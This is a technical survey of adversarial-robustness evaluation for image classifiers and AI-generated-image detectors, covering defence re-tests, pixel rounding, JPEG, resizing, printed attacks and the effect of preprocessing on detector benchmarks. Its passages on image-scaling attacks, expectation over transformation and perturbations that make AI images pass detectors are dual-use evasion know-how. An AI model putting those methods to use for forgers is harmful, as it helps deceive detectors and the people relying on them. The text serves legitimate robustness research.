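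On CIFAR-100, the claim held up better. Raising the number of attack steps from 7 to 200 lowered the accuracy of a logit-squeezed network from 37.1% to 26.0% and that of an adversarially trained one from 20.1% to 16.5%. The logit-squeezed network lost more accuracy but remained the more accurate of the two. However, the adversarially trained network was a weak baseline because its training used adversarial examples from only two PGD steps.

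### Later tests of label smoothing and logit squeezing

In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared a network trained with label smoothing alone to an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255. They chose the amount of smoothing that gave the best result under 20-step PGD.

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps of ε/5 | 64.0% | 52.3% |
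| PGD, 20 steps of ε/10 | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps of ε/10, margin loss | 74.1% | 50.7% |
| The same with 20 restarts from computed starting points | 0.15% | 49.1% |
| APGD, 100 steps | 6.9% | 49.4% |

Doubling the number of steps and halving their size made the attack on the smoothed network weaker by almost 11 points.

The stronger attack, which produced the drop from 74.1% to 0.15%, kept the same loss, step size and number of steps per run, but ran 20 times from starting points computed to push the class scores in different directions. This barely changed the description of the attack but raised the computation about twentyfold. Fu and colleagues consider the starting points the most effective of the improvements they tried, but they did not test 20 ordinary random restarts, which would have separated the effect of the starting points from that of the extra runs.

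PGD seems to have failed here because it got stuck at local maxima, since larger steps and new starting points succeeded. Overconfidence cannot explain the failure. With Fu and colleagues' label smoothing and ten classes, the target probability is 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each wrong one. A network that matches these targets has a margin of ln(0.19/0.09), or about 0.75, which is far too small for the cross-entropy gradient to vanish. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) also attributes gradient masking to label smoothing, and demonstrates the masking with a network that combines smoothing with one-step adversarial training.

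In *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Kanai, Yamada and colleagues tested the two 2019 methods, logit squeezing and label smoothing, on two CIFAR-10 networks. Under APGD with five restarts, accuracy on the two networks was 0.3% and 0.0% with logit squeezing, and 1.4% and 0.8% with label smoothing. Under the targeted version of APGD, all four accuracies were zero, even though they had tuned the strength of each defence separately for each attack.

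Under Square Attack, by contrast, networks using the same methods kept an accuracy of between 20% and 38%, compared with under 1% for networks without a defence. Kanai and colleagues take this as evidence that the methods do more than mask gradients. They may be right that the methods make a random search harder, but the targeted attack shows that adversarial examples existed for every image.

Neither team used the random noise that Shafahi and colleagues had found essential, so the later tests refute label smoothing and logit squeezing as defences on their own, but not the full 2019 recipe. The 40.9% measured with the inventors' own attack remains an upper bound for that recipe, and the results for its components are a good reason to expect a lower figure.

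### Recent re-tests

The pattern continued in 2025, when *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* re-tested a classifier that combines predictions from several network layers and noisy image resolutions. At ε = 8/255, its robust accuracy fell from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100. The re-test found severe gradient masking and used standard adaptive attack techniques. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) targets another recent type of defence, which adds dummy classes to the classifier.

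Inventors now often publish an adaptive attack together with the defence. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) does this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The defence measures a response p to each image and compares it with a detection threshold τ. The adaptive attack maximises

cross-entropy − β · max(0, p − τ)

The first term rewards an error and the second penalises a response above the threshold. The weight β sets the balance between them.

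| β | Robust accuracy with the defence | Without the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 27.2% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 34.7% | 2.6% |

This change is small, since it alters one number and adds no steps, but it moves the result by 12.4 points, and not always in the same direction. At β = 0 the attack ignores the detector, while at β = 1 it is less able to cause errors, as the last column shows. The three values do not show where the minimum lies. A tester could also run all three attacks on every image and count an image as robust only if it withstood all of them. The result might be lower than 27.2% and could not be higher.

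The right change to an attack depends on how the defence works. *ATAC* (2025), another defence for CLIP, corrects images that its detector flags. The paper tests it with two adaptive attacks, one of which triggers the correction and then looks for an error in the whole system's output. An attack that only tried to avoid detection would not have tested for errors after correction. The paper also compares the results with those of ordinary PGD and gives each attack's running time per image, which shows how much extra computation each drop in accuracy required.

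Adaptive attacks run by a defence's inventors test it better than ordinary PGD alone, but the inventors have little incentive to keep searching for a stronger attack once the result looks respectable. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences, which is the best reason to have a second team test each defence.

### Which defences get a second test

Researchers who re-test defences usually start with one that looks suspicious. Others pick cases for teaching, as Tramèr and colleagues did when they chose 13 defences that made good examples. Publication adds a further bias because failed attacks usually go unpublished. *Keep It Real* (2025) is a rarer kind of study because it covers the challenges of attacking defences that compress images. These cases therefore show that large errors are possible and were common among the defences researchers chose, but not how common they are overall.

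Two of the re-tests come closer to giving a failure rate because they covered whole groups of papers. Athalye and colleagues broke seven of the nine ICLR defences at least partly. Even if those nine were a random sample of similar defences, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 97%. Croce and Hein found drops of more than 10 percentage points for 13 of 49 classifiers, or 27%. Several of the classifiers came from the same papers, so the 49 cases are not independent.

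The two rates also measure different things. Athalye and colleagues left out defences with proofs and wrote new attacks where they needed them, while Croce and Hein included many variants of adversarial training and used one fixed test. Croce and Hein also had to leave out some defences because the inventors did not reply or could not supply a model or code. If those defences were weaker than the ones tested, 27% is too low, but nobody can check that without the models.

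## Processing between the attack and the classifier

After an attack's search ends, software often rounds, compresses or resizes the image before the classifier receives it. Each step can erase part of the perturbation or enlarge it, which can change the test result.

### Rounding to whole pixel values

An ordinary image file stores brightness only as whole numbers. If a pixel has the value 100 and the attack adds 0.4, saving the image rounds the pixel back to 100 and removes the change. If the attack adds 0.6, saving rounds the pixel up to 101, a larger change than the attack computed.

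The linear score shows how suddenly this loss sets in. An attack that minimises the Euclidean length of the perturbation changes each pixel in proportion to its weight. If the weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the changes do too, with some standard deviation s in brightness levels. The average share of the score shift that remains after rounding is

(2/s) · [ φ(0.5/s) + φ(1.5/s) + φ(2.5/s) + … ]

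where φ is the standard normal density.

| Typical change s, in levels | Share of the shift left after rounding |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 99% |

Rounding to whole pixel levels most affects attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation. These attacks make small changes and stop just past the decision boundary, so losing even 1% of the perturbation can restore the correct label. Rounding does not change PGD's output if the attack starts from the original image and moves every pixel by whole levels, but a random starting point usually adds fractions of a level.

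In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019), Bu, Duan and colleagues ran 20 published tools with default settings and measured their success rates before and after rounding. Fourteen tools succeeded less often after rounding, and eight lost more than half of their successes. The table shows five tools they ran on 100 ImageNet images. BIM is the repeated-step attack without a random start, and NES-PGD estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs.

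| Attack | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 100% | 100% |
| L-BFGS | 100% | 77% |
| NES-PGD | 100% | 53% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 100% | 10% |

The tools attacked different networks, so the table isn't a ranking. It does show that BIM's whole-level steps protect it from rounding. When Bu and colleagues instead ran BIM from the Foolbox library, rounding eliminated 90% of its successes. By default, Foolbox searched between the original image and the adversarial one for a point closer to the decision boundary, which left fractional pixel values.

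In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner wrote that rounding pixel values "will slightly degrade" an adversarial example. They repaired damaged examples by changing one pixel value at a time, and counted successes only after rounding. Bu and colleagues found that this repair greatly improved the results on handwritten digits. Anyone who skips the repair and counts successes before rounding may report many adversarial images that an ordinary image file cannot store. Unlike a weak search, this mistake makes a classifier look less robust than it is against saved images.

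Rounding does not remove the underlying vulnerability. Bu and colleagues also built an attack that tries only whole-number changes and needs no gradients, and it succeeded on close to 100% of images.

### JPEG compression

JPEG rounds the values of frequency components instead of pixels. The software separates brightness from colour, cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block by 64 frequency components, from its average brightness to its finest checkerboard pattern. It divides each component by a step size, rounds the result to a whole number and stores it. To display the image, the software multiplies each stored number by its step size. Lower quality settings use larger steps, and fine patterns generally get larger steps than coarse ones.

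Suppose a component has a step size of 10. If an attack raises it from 41 to 44, both values round to 40 and the change disappears. If the attack raises it from 44 to 47, the values round to 40 and 50, so the change grows from 3 to 10.

At quality 75, the common libjpeg software uses rounding steps from 5 to 61 for brightness. Changing every pixel of a grey block by 1 level changes each component by at most 8, because the squares of the 64 components have the same sum as the squares of the 64 pixels. A component that started at zero therefore returns to zero if its step exceeds 16. With changes of 10 levels, the limit rises to 80, so a component can remain nonzero even at the largest step.

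Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, measured how the effect of compression depends on the perturbation size, ε. They attacked an ImageNet classifier with a single gradient step, then compressed the images at JPG quality 75. Without an attack, the classifier was 58% accurate.

| ε, in brightness levels | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after the attack and JPEG |
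|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

JPEG compression restored 25 of the 35 percentage points of accuracy lost at ε = 1, but only 8 of 49 at ε = 10. Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether any disturbance of that size would help by shuffling the positions of the pixel changes that JPEG had made at ε = 1. Accuracy fell to 7% with the shuffled changes, so the recovery came from the structure of the changes. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) also attributes the recovery mainly to the suppression of fine detail.

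These attackers did not know that the images would be compressed. An attacker who knows this can include compression in the search by replacing JPEG's rounding with a smooth approximation that lets gradients through. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) compared the two cases at quality 25 and ε = 4/255, using ten-step attacks on images from ten easy ImageNet classes.

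| Network | No JPEG | JPEG that the attack ignores | JPEG included in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6% | 99% | 28% |
| Vision transformer | 4% | 90% | 11% |

ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 71 points although the classifier, the compression and the budget were the same. When the attack ignored compression, ResNet-50 was vulnerable only at the high quality settings of 75 and 95.

Räber and colleagues also tried compression by neural networks and concluded that it defends better than JPEG. With one such method, ELIC, ResNet-50 kept 54% accuracy when the attack included the compression. But their attack ran for only ten steps, and a gradient passed through a second deep network may be unreliable, so a longer attack could narrow the gap with JPEG.

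### Why the order matters

Take one frequency component with the value 23 and a step size of 10. Compression alone turns it into 20.

| Noise | Noise, then compression | Compression, then noise |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 24 becomes 20 | 20 becomes 21 |
| +4 | 27 becomes 30 | 20 becomes 24 |

Compared with the compressed original, the small noise has no effect if it is added before compression and its full effect if it is added after. The larger noise produces a difference of 10 if it is added before compression and 4 if it is added after. A paper that reports "noise and JPEG compression" without giving the order could therefore be describing either of two different tests.

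Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, studied attacks on images that had already been compressed. On CIFAR-100, a one-step attack left a ResNet-18 with 23.4% accuracy when the images were uncompressed and 8.5% when they were compressed before the attack. They argue that compression brings the decision boundary closer to the image.

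The 15-point gap is weaker evidence for that explanation than it looks, because compression alone can lower accuracy and the attacker's budget is measured from the compressed image, so the total distance from the original can exceed ε. Evans and colleagues state that the budgets were identical, but their default settings list ε = 0.01 for the ordinary one-step attack and 0.02 for the version after JPEG. The 23.4% figure is for ε = 0.03. Their theoretical argument is also incomplete. It limits how quickly the scores can change, which guarantees a minimum distance to the boundary, but their proposition is about a maximum distance.

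### Resizing and cropping

Most classifiers accept one image size, so software shrinks larger images first. Nearest-neighbour scaling keeps some pixels and discards the rest. Bilinear interpolation blends the pixels on either side of each sampling point. Anti-aliasing averages over a wider area the more the image is shrunk, so that every original pixel contributes to the result.

A row of pixels might all have the value 100, except for one of 200. If the row is shrunk to a fifth of its length and the 200 pixel lies exactly at a sampling point, bilinear interpolation without anti-aliasing returns 200 there, because it doesn't use the more distant pixels. With anti-aliasing, it returns 120.

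Averaging pixels and sampling them can have very different effects on a fine-grained perturbation. If each pixel moves up or down by 8 levels with independent signs, the average over a square of 25 pixels typically moves by only 8/√25, or 1.6 levels. Sampling one pixel in 25 keeps the full 8-level change at that pixel but discards the other 24.

Popular frameworks resize images differently. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) lists OpenCV for Caffe, Pillow for PyTorch and a separate implementation for TensorFlow. According to *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020), OpenCV and TensorFlow were vulnerable by default to attacks that exploit missing anti-aliasing, while Pillow was harder to attack. A PyTorch user could lose that protection by switching to a faster, OpenCV-based version of the image tools.

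These image-scaling attacks, which *Decamouflage* (2020) traces to Xiao and colleagues, hide one picture inside another. The attacker starts from a source image S, perhaps of a sheep, and a smaller target image T, perhaps of a wolf. Scaling is a matrix product, as *Adversarial RAW* (2022) writes it, so the attacker looks for the smallest change Δ for which

L · (S + Δ) · R ≈ T

The matrices L and R contain the weights that the scaling software gives to each row and column. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) requires the large image to still look like S, the sheep, and the small one to look like T, the wolf. Nearest-neighbour scaling from 1,120 by 1,120 pixels to 224 by 224 keeps one pixel in 25, so the attacker can overwrite those 4% of pixels with the wolf and leave the rest of the sheep unchanged.

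The attacker needs to know the scaling algorithm and the output size, but nothing about the classifier. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* reports success rates near 100% against vulnerable software. If the tester's library uses different scaling weights, the downscaled image may still show the original subject, such as a sheep. The usual limit of 8 levels per pixel describes this attack poorly, because the attack alters few pixels but may change them by far more than that.

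Cropping shifts the perturbation relative to the network's weights, and by the earlier calculation a shift of one pixel can remove most of the effect. Even a smaller shift can be enough. In *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), a classifier labelled an altered picture of a cat as a desktop computer, but labelled it as a cat again after a zoom of 1.002. On the network's usual input of 299 pixels, that zoom moves the pixels at the edge by about 0.3 pixels.

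### Printing and photographing

Printing an image and photographing the printout applies several of these changes at once. For *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone. They held the phone roughly straight but did not control the light or the distance. Software then used codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten and crop the pictures.

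The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly again after the transformation. Each row below comes from 102 randomly chosen images at ε = 16.

| Attack | Accuracy on the files | Accuracy on the photographs | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Repeated small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

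The attack that was most effective on the image files was the least effective once the images were photographed, reversing the ranking. The 24-point gap between the first and last rows is well outside the sampling error. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps produce subtler patterns, which the camera destroys more easily.

A second experiment used only images that the classifier had mislabelled with at least 80% confidence. High confidence did not protect the patterns made by the least-likely-label attack, whose destruction rate rose to 87.5%. The rate for the one-step attack fell to 5.1%.

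They also applied single edits to 1,000 images. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the adversarial images from the first two attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression could destroy 80% to 90% of those from the iterative attacks.

### The dispute of 2017

Kurakin and colleagues kept the camera in front of the page. Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested what happens when it moves in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017). They perturbed 100 pictures of stop signs to fool YOLO, a network that finds and labels objects in a scene, using a large ε of 51 for the one-step attack. They then printed the pictures on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. The table shows how often YOLO found the sign.

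| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One-step attack | 57% | 29% |
| Repeated small steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

The last two attacks cut the detection rate by more than 30 points at half a metre, but none of the three had a visible effect at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues also drove a car towards larger printed signs and found that YOLO rarely misread the altered ones. They concluded that a car would recognise the sign correctly in most frames, and that adversarial examples might be just a curiosity unless someone could build one that works under most viewing conditions.

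The distance test could show little effect, because YOLO already missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres. But in another of Lu and colleagues' comparisons, which used only 30 signs, one-step perturbations computed for a separate sign classifier worked better from further away. They reduced YOLO's detection rate from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres, but only from 67% to 47% at half a metre. Lu and colleagues attribute this difference to coarser patterns, and accept that a perturbation can be most effective at a particular distance.

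Athalye answered within about a week with images that fooled a classifier at many scales and angles. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out the method, which they call expectation over transformation. Instead of attacking one fixed image, the attacker chooses a distribution T of transformations t, such as rotations and changes of light, and looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

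E[ log P(target label | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Both averages run over transformations drawn from T. The first term rewards the attacker's chosen wrong label. The second penalises visible differences d from the original x, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. At each step, the attacker draws a batch of transformations, computes the gradient through each one and moves the pixels in the direction of the average gradient.

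The linear score shows how much larger a perturbation this generality requires. Suppose the image can land in k positions, and the weights that multiply the perturbation in different positions are independent and normally distributed. An attack computed for one position produces the full shift in the score there and almost none elsewhere. An attack computed for the average over all positions produces about 1/√k of the full shift in each. With 25 positions, it needs five times the perturbation budget to restore the full shift. Athalye and colleagues also observed that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation.

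They tested the method in simulation and on two objects from a colour 3D printer.

| Test | Classified as the attacker's target | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, 1,000 random transformations each | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 textures on simulated objects, 100 random poses each | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, 100 photographs (target: rifle) | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, 100 photographs (target: espresso) | 59% | 10% |

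The transformations for flat images included rotation by up to 22.5 degrees and scaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4. For the printed objects, Athalye and colleagues also modelled camera noise, lighting and errors in the printer's colours. They printed only two objects, but one would have been enough to refute the idea that no adversarial pattern can survive a moving camera.

The experiments' results are compatible. Lu and colleagues showed that their attacks, which ignored the camera's movement, mostly failed once the camera moved. Athalye and colleagues showed that an attack designed for movement can succeed, but they attacked a classifier that receives one object at a time, whereas YOLO must also locate the object.

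Lu and colleagues argued this point further in October 2017, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They tested another team's signs, made with the method in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), which also optimises over varying distances and angles. The signs fooled neither YOLO nor Faster R-CNN. The other team had cropped each photograph to the sign and resized it before classification, which detectors do not normally do.

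By December 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, by Lu, Sibai and Fabry, had described physical objects that fooled both detectors, though only with large perturbations. *ShapeShifter* (2018) also fooled Faster R-CNN, with changes a person would probably notice. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) used posters and stickers to hide stop signs from a detector at varying distances. These results answered the question Lu and colleagues had raised in July, but they did not show that a barely visible pattern could do the same.

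*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) tested faint perturbations of flat printed images, with ε between 2 and 16. Printing destroyed the ordinary one-step and PGD perturbations, whereas Kurakin and colleagues had found that it did less damage to the one-step attack. The researchers then computed the loss from predictions on the printed and photographed image and passed the gradient back as if printing had not changed the image. Accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many cases. The same perturbations worked poorly on the original files, so a tester who attacked only the files would have missed them.

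## Laboratory tests of AI-image detectors

JPEG compression removes the finest detail from an image. A person can still recognise a cat without that detail, and an object classifier usually can too. An AI-image detector may have little other evidence, because a generator can draw the cat correctly and still leave faint patterns in the pixels. Compression can therefore erase an attack on a detector, the evidence the detector needs, or both.

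### Where the evidence lies

Duan (2025), in *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection*, passed real photographs through the autoencoder that produces the final pixels in the image generator Stable Diffusion. The rebuilt photographs showed the same scenes, but their high-frequency patterns resembled those of Stable Diffusion's own images. JPEG compression, resizing and added noise obscured these patterns.

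Detectors depend on such patterns to different degrees.

- A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of real and AI-generated images. Many are convolutional networks (CNNs), which capture fine texture well.
- A detector built on a general image encoder starts from a large network such as CLIP, and often trains only a small classifier on its output.
- A training-free detector computes a score from an existing model without labelled examples. The score may be the error with which an autoencoder rebuilds the image, or the amount by which an encoder's output changes when the detector adds noise.

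In *CO-SPY*, Cheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) compared two detectors that look for pixel-level traces with two that rely more on an image's content. Mild JPEG compression, at random qualities from 75 to 95, lowered the first pair's accuracy by about 17 points and the second pair's by about 2. This difference is partly a floor effect, because the content-based detectors were only about 50% accurate on images from recent generators, no better than guessing, and so could not get much worse. But they also stayed accurate under compression on images from older generators, where their accuracy had room to fall.

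De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, filtered out fine detail to see which frequencies each kind of detector uses. A CLIP-based detector did best when the filter removed all frequencies above 0.2 on their scale. A comparable CNN needed frequencies up to 0.3 to do about as well.

### Settings inside training-free detectors

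A training-free detector's settings can change its test results even without an attack. Zhou and Wang (2026) built their own versions of two published detectors and changed one setting at a time in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* Their test set had 800 real photographs and 100 images from each of seven generators.

The first detector measures reconstruction error with LPIPS, a distance between images computed from the inner layers of a neural network. Changing that network from AlexNet to VGG-16, which takes one line of code, raised the AUC over all images from 0.740 to 0.825.

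Resizing had a larger effect on individual generators. One version of the test resizes each image to 512 pixels on its shorter side before cropping it, and the other only crops it. The table gives the AUC with VGG-16.

| Generator | Resized | Not resized |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 0.911 | 0.528 |
| ADM | 0.772 | 0.697 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.807 | 0.840 |
| Midjourney | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| All seven | 0.825 | 0.785 |

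With 100 AI-generated and 800 real images, the 95% margin of sampling error for an AUC is about ±0.06 near 0.5 and smaller near 1. The changes for BigGAN and Midjourney are far larger than that. They go in opposite directions and largely cancel out, so the overall AUC changes by only 0.04.

The second detector adds random noise to an image and measures how similar the outputs of DINOv2, a general image encoder, are before and after. It is based on the assumption that the output changes less for real photographs than for AI-generated images. Zhou and Wang varied the standard deviation σ of the noise, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The noise is part of the detector, so this experiment involves no attacker.

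| σ | BigGAN | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.967 | 0.534 | 0.793 |
| 0.05 | 0.933 | 0.405 | 0.691 |
| 0.10 | 0.851 | 0.336 | 0.614 |
| 0.30 | 0.446 | 0.149 | 0.361 |

An AUC of 0.149 means the score separates the two groups well but ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing the score would give an AUC of 0.851. At σ = 0.30, the encoder's output kept an average similarity of 0.65 for the Stable Diffusion images and 0.39 for real photographs. Zhou and Wang suggest that the generator's smooth output explains the difference, but they did not test this.

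Users cannot fix the problem by reversing every score, because at σ = 0.05 the scores for Stable Diffusion images would need reversing and those for BigGAN images would not. To reverse only the right scores, a user would have to know which generator made each image, and would therefore already know that the image was AI-generated.

A programming error probably didn't cause this, since a wrong sign would have reversed the results for all seven generators. Image scores from two runs with fresh noise also had a correlation of 0.989.

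### When compression seems to help

JPEG compression appeared to improve detection in one version of the reconstruction detector, the one with AlexNet and resizing. Its overall AUC rose from 0.740 on the original files to 0.757 at quality 70 and 0.762 at quality 50. AUC fell under compression in the other three versions.

Zhou and Wang attribute part of the rise to file formats. Their images came from GenImage, a public collection in which the real photographs have been JPEG-compressed and the AI-generated images are PNG files, saved without loss.

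Suppose a photograph and an AI-generated image both start with a frequency component of 23, and JPEG compression rounds it to a multiple of 10. The photograph was compressed before it entered the collection, so its file already holds 20, while the AI-generated image was saved as a PNG and still holds 23. If the tester compresses both with the same rounding step, only the AI-generated image changes, from 23 to 20. In practice the second compression often uses a coarser step than the first, so photographs change too, but usually less.

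This difference can change the AUC even if the detector has become no better at recognising AI-generated images. The detector treats a low reconstruction error as a sign of AI. If the first compression removes detail that the autoencoder rebuilds badly, the error falls for the AI-generated images and hardly changes for the photographs. The gap between the groups then widens, and the AUC rises because of the collectors' file format.

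To reduce the effect, Zhou and Wang saved every image as a JPEG at quality 95 and only then compressed it further.

| Version | Before further compression | Quality 70 | Quality 50 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, original files | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.762 | +0.022 |
| AlexNet, all saved at 95 first | 0.749 | 0.753 | 0.760 | +0.011 |
| VGG-16, original files | 0.825 | 0.794 | 0.776 | −0.049 |
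| VGG-16, all saved at 95 first | 0.835 | 0.790 | 0.775 | −0.060 |

The correction halved the apparent benefit. That estimate is still imprecise, because each overall AUC has a sampling error of about ±0.025. The error of a change measured on the same images is probably smaller, but Zhou and Wang give no confidence intervals. The correction is also incomplete, because it gives all files the same final compression at quality 95 but doesn't remove any coarser rounding the photographs already had.

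BigGAN accounts for the rest of the gain. Its AUC rose from 0.879 at quality 95 to 0.979 at quality 50, well outside the sampling error. Each generator supplied 100 images, so the overall AUC is the average of the seven separate ones, and BigGAN's gain of 0.100 adds 0.014 to it. The overall gain was only 0.011, so the AUCs for the other six generators must have fallen slightly on average.

The correction, saving the files at quality 95, was meant to hold the AUC steady but had already raised BigGAN's from 0.812 to 0.879. VGG-16's AUC rose similarly under compression, from 0.934 to 0.984, while the noise-response detector's barely changed. Zhou and Wang attribute the effect to how compression interacts with BigGAN's small, enlarged images. If they are right, the detector may partly be recognising enlargement. The audit did not include enlarged real photographs, which would be a useful control.

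### When a classifier learns the file format

A classifier can learn the same difference in format during training. Duan trained one classifier on real photographs and their reconstructions by Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, and a second on the same reconstructions and JPEG-compressed photographs. The table shows the share of test images that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Photographs used in training | Real | Real, compressed | AI | AI, compressed |
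|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 97.5% | 99.3% | 3.2% |
| JPEG-compressed | 26.6% | 83.1% | 100% | 21% |

The second classifier labelled 73.4% of the ordinary photographs as AI-generated and 79% of the compressed AI-generated images as real. Duan concludes that the classifier relies completely on traces of compression. This conclusion is slightly too strong, since the classifier still labelled about a quarter of the ordinary photographs correctly, but the file format clearly affected its answers more than the image's origin did.

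The classifier in the first row missed 96.8% of the compressed AI-generated images, even though Duan had not compressed the photographs for it. A classifier can therefore label nearly every compressed image real without having learned that compression means "real", if compression removes the traces it learned to associate with AI.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in many detectors. For their benchmark, AIGIBench, the researchers retrained 11 detectors on the same images and averaged the results over 25 test sets. After JPEG compression at quality 50, nine of the 11 detected fewer than 8% of AI-generated images. The table shows four detectors before and after compression.

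| Detector | AI images detected | Real images correct | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 63.0% → 0.0% | 96.8% → 100.0% | 82.6% → 48.7% |
| NPR | 41.9% → 0.2% | 93.8% → 100.0% | 73.9% → 59.2% |
| CLIPDetection | 71.5% → 33.0% | 73.3% → 91.1% | 75.6% → 71.6% |
| CNNDetection | 11.6% → 17.2% | 98.2% → 94.3% | 67.0% → 63.7% |

Average precision measures how well a detector's scores rank AI-generated images above real ones across all thresholds. With equal numbers of each, random scores give about 50%. SAFE fell to that level, so no other threshold could have restored its performance. CLIPDetection lost more than half of its detection rate but only 4 points of average precision, which suggests that compression mainly moved its scores below a fixed threshold.

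CNNDetection was the only detector to identify more AI-generated images after compression, though it identified very few before compression. The increase may be due to its usual training, which De Rosa and colleagues describe as including compressed and blurred images.

Other edits changed the detectors' ranking. When Li and colleagues shrank images to half size and enlarged them again, SAFE's detection rate fell from 63.0% to 16.2%, while that of another detector, LGrad, rose from 39.6% to 57.2%. Averages over several edits can hide such differences. Li and colleagues name FreqNet as one of the two best detectors in the robustness test, but it averaged 44.9% across the edits and detected only 1.4% of images under JPEG compression.

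### Resizing or cropping

Resizing an image to fit a detector can smooth away fine traces, while cropping keeps them but discards the rest of the picture. The table shows what happened when Li and colleagues replaced resizing with cropping for six detectors.

| Detector | AI images detected | Real images correct | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 66.5% → 63.0% | 63.3% → 96.8% | 68.6% → 82.6% |
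| FreqNet | 66.4% → 63.5% | 65.9% → 84.6% | 70.1% → 80.0% |
| NPR | 41.9% → 36.9% | 93.8% → 99.3% | 73.9% → 81.9% |
| CLIPDetection | 71.5% → 56.1% | 73.3% → 76.9% | 75.6% → 68.4% |

Cropping raised overall accuracy for five of the six detectors, by as much as 15 points for SAFE. Li and colleagues point out that nearly all of the gain came from real images, while the detection rate for AI-generated images stayed about the same or fell. A tester who counted only detected AI images would have concluded that cropping slightly hurts detectors.

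Average precision also rose for those five detectors, so the gain is more than a shift in the threshold. Average precision fell for CLIPDetection, which may depend more on having the whole image. SAFE gained so much because its inventors had proposed cropping, and resizing had taken it away from the conditions they designed it for.

Papers often leave out preprocessing choices such as resizing and cropping. Duan reviewed seven papers on AI-image detection from 2023 to 2025, along with public discussions of their code. For four of them, someone had obtained results that differed from the published ones. Discussion with the inventors explained or resolved three of these cases. In one of the three, the results matched the paper once the testers restored missing preprocessing steps. Seven hand-picked papers are not enough to estimate the field's failure rate, but they show that unreported resizing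 or cropping is a practical problem.

### Perturbations borrowed from another detector

The edits described so far follow fixed procedures, but Carlini and Farid computed perturbations from gradients in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (2020), an early study of this kind. According to *RAID*, they lowered a classifier's AUC from 0.95 to 0.0005 with full access to it. Perturbations computed on a substitute classifier lowered the AUC to 0.22, which means the detector still ranked real and fake images in the wrong order more often than not.

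A perturbation's success against a detector depends on which detector it was computed for. De Rosa and colleagues tested four attacks on four CNNs and four CLIP-based detectors. Three of the attacks compute a separate perturbation for each image, and those perturbations always succeeded against the detector they were computed for. When perturbations computed for one family of detectors were used against the other, the success rate stayed below 46% at the lower attack strength and below 64% at the higher one.

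De Rosa and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in frequency. Perturbations computed for CNNs were strongest at medium to high frequencies, while those computed for CLIP-based detectors were strongest at medium to low frequencies. A fine-grained pattern therefore has little effect on a detector that mostly uses coarse detail.

The average success rate also combines two kinds of attack that affected the detectors differently. CNNs were vulnerable to borrowed perturbations that make AI-generated images pass as real, which is what most forgers want. CLIP-based detectors resisted these better. They were weaker against perturbations that make real photographs look AI-generated, but only at strengths that visibly damage the picture.

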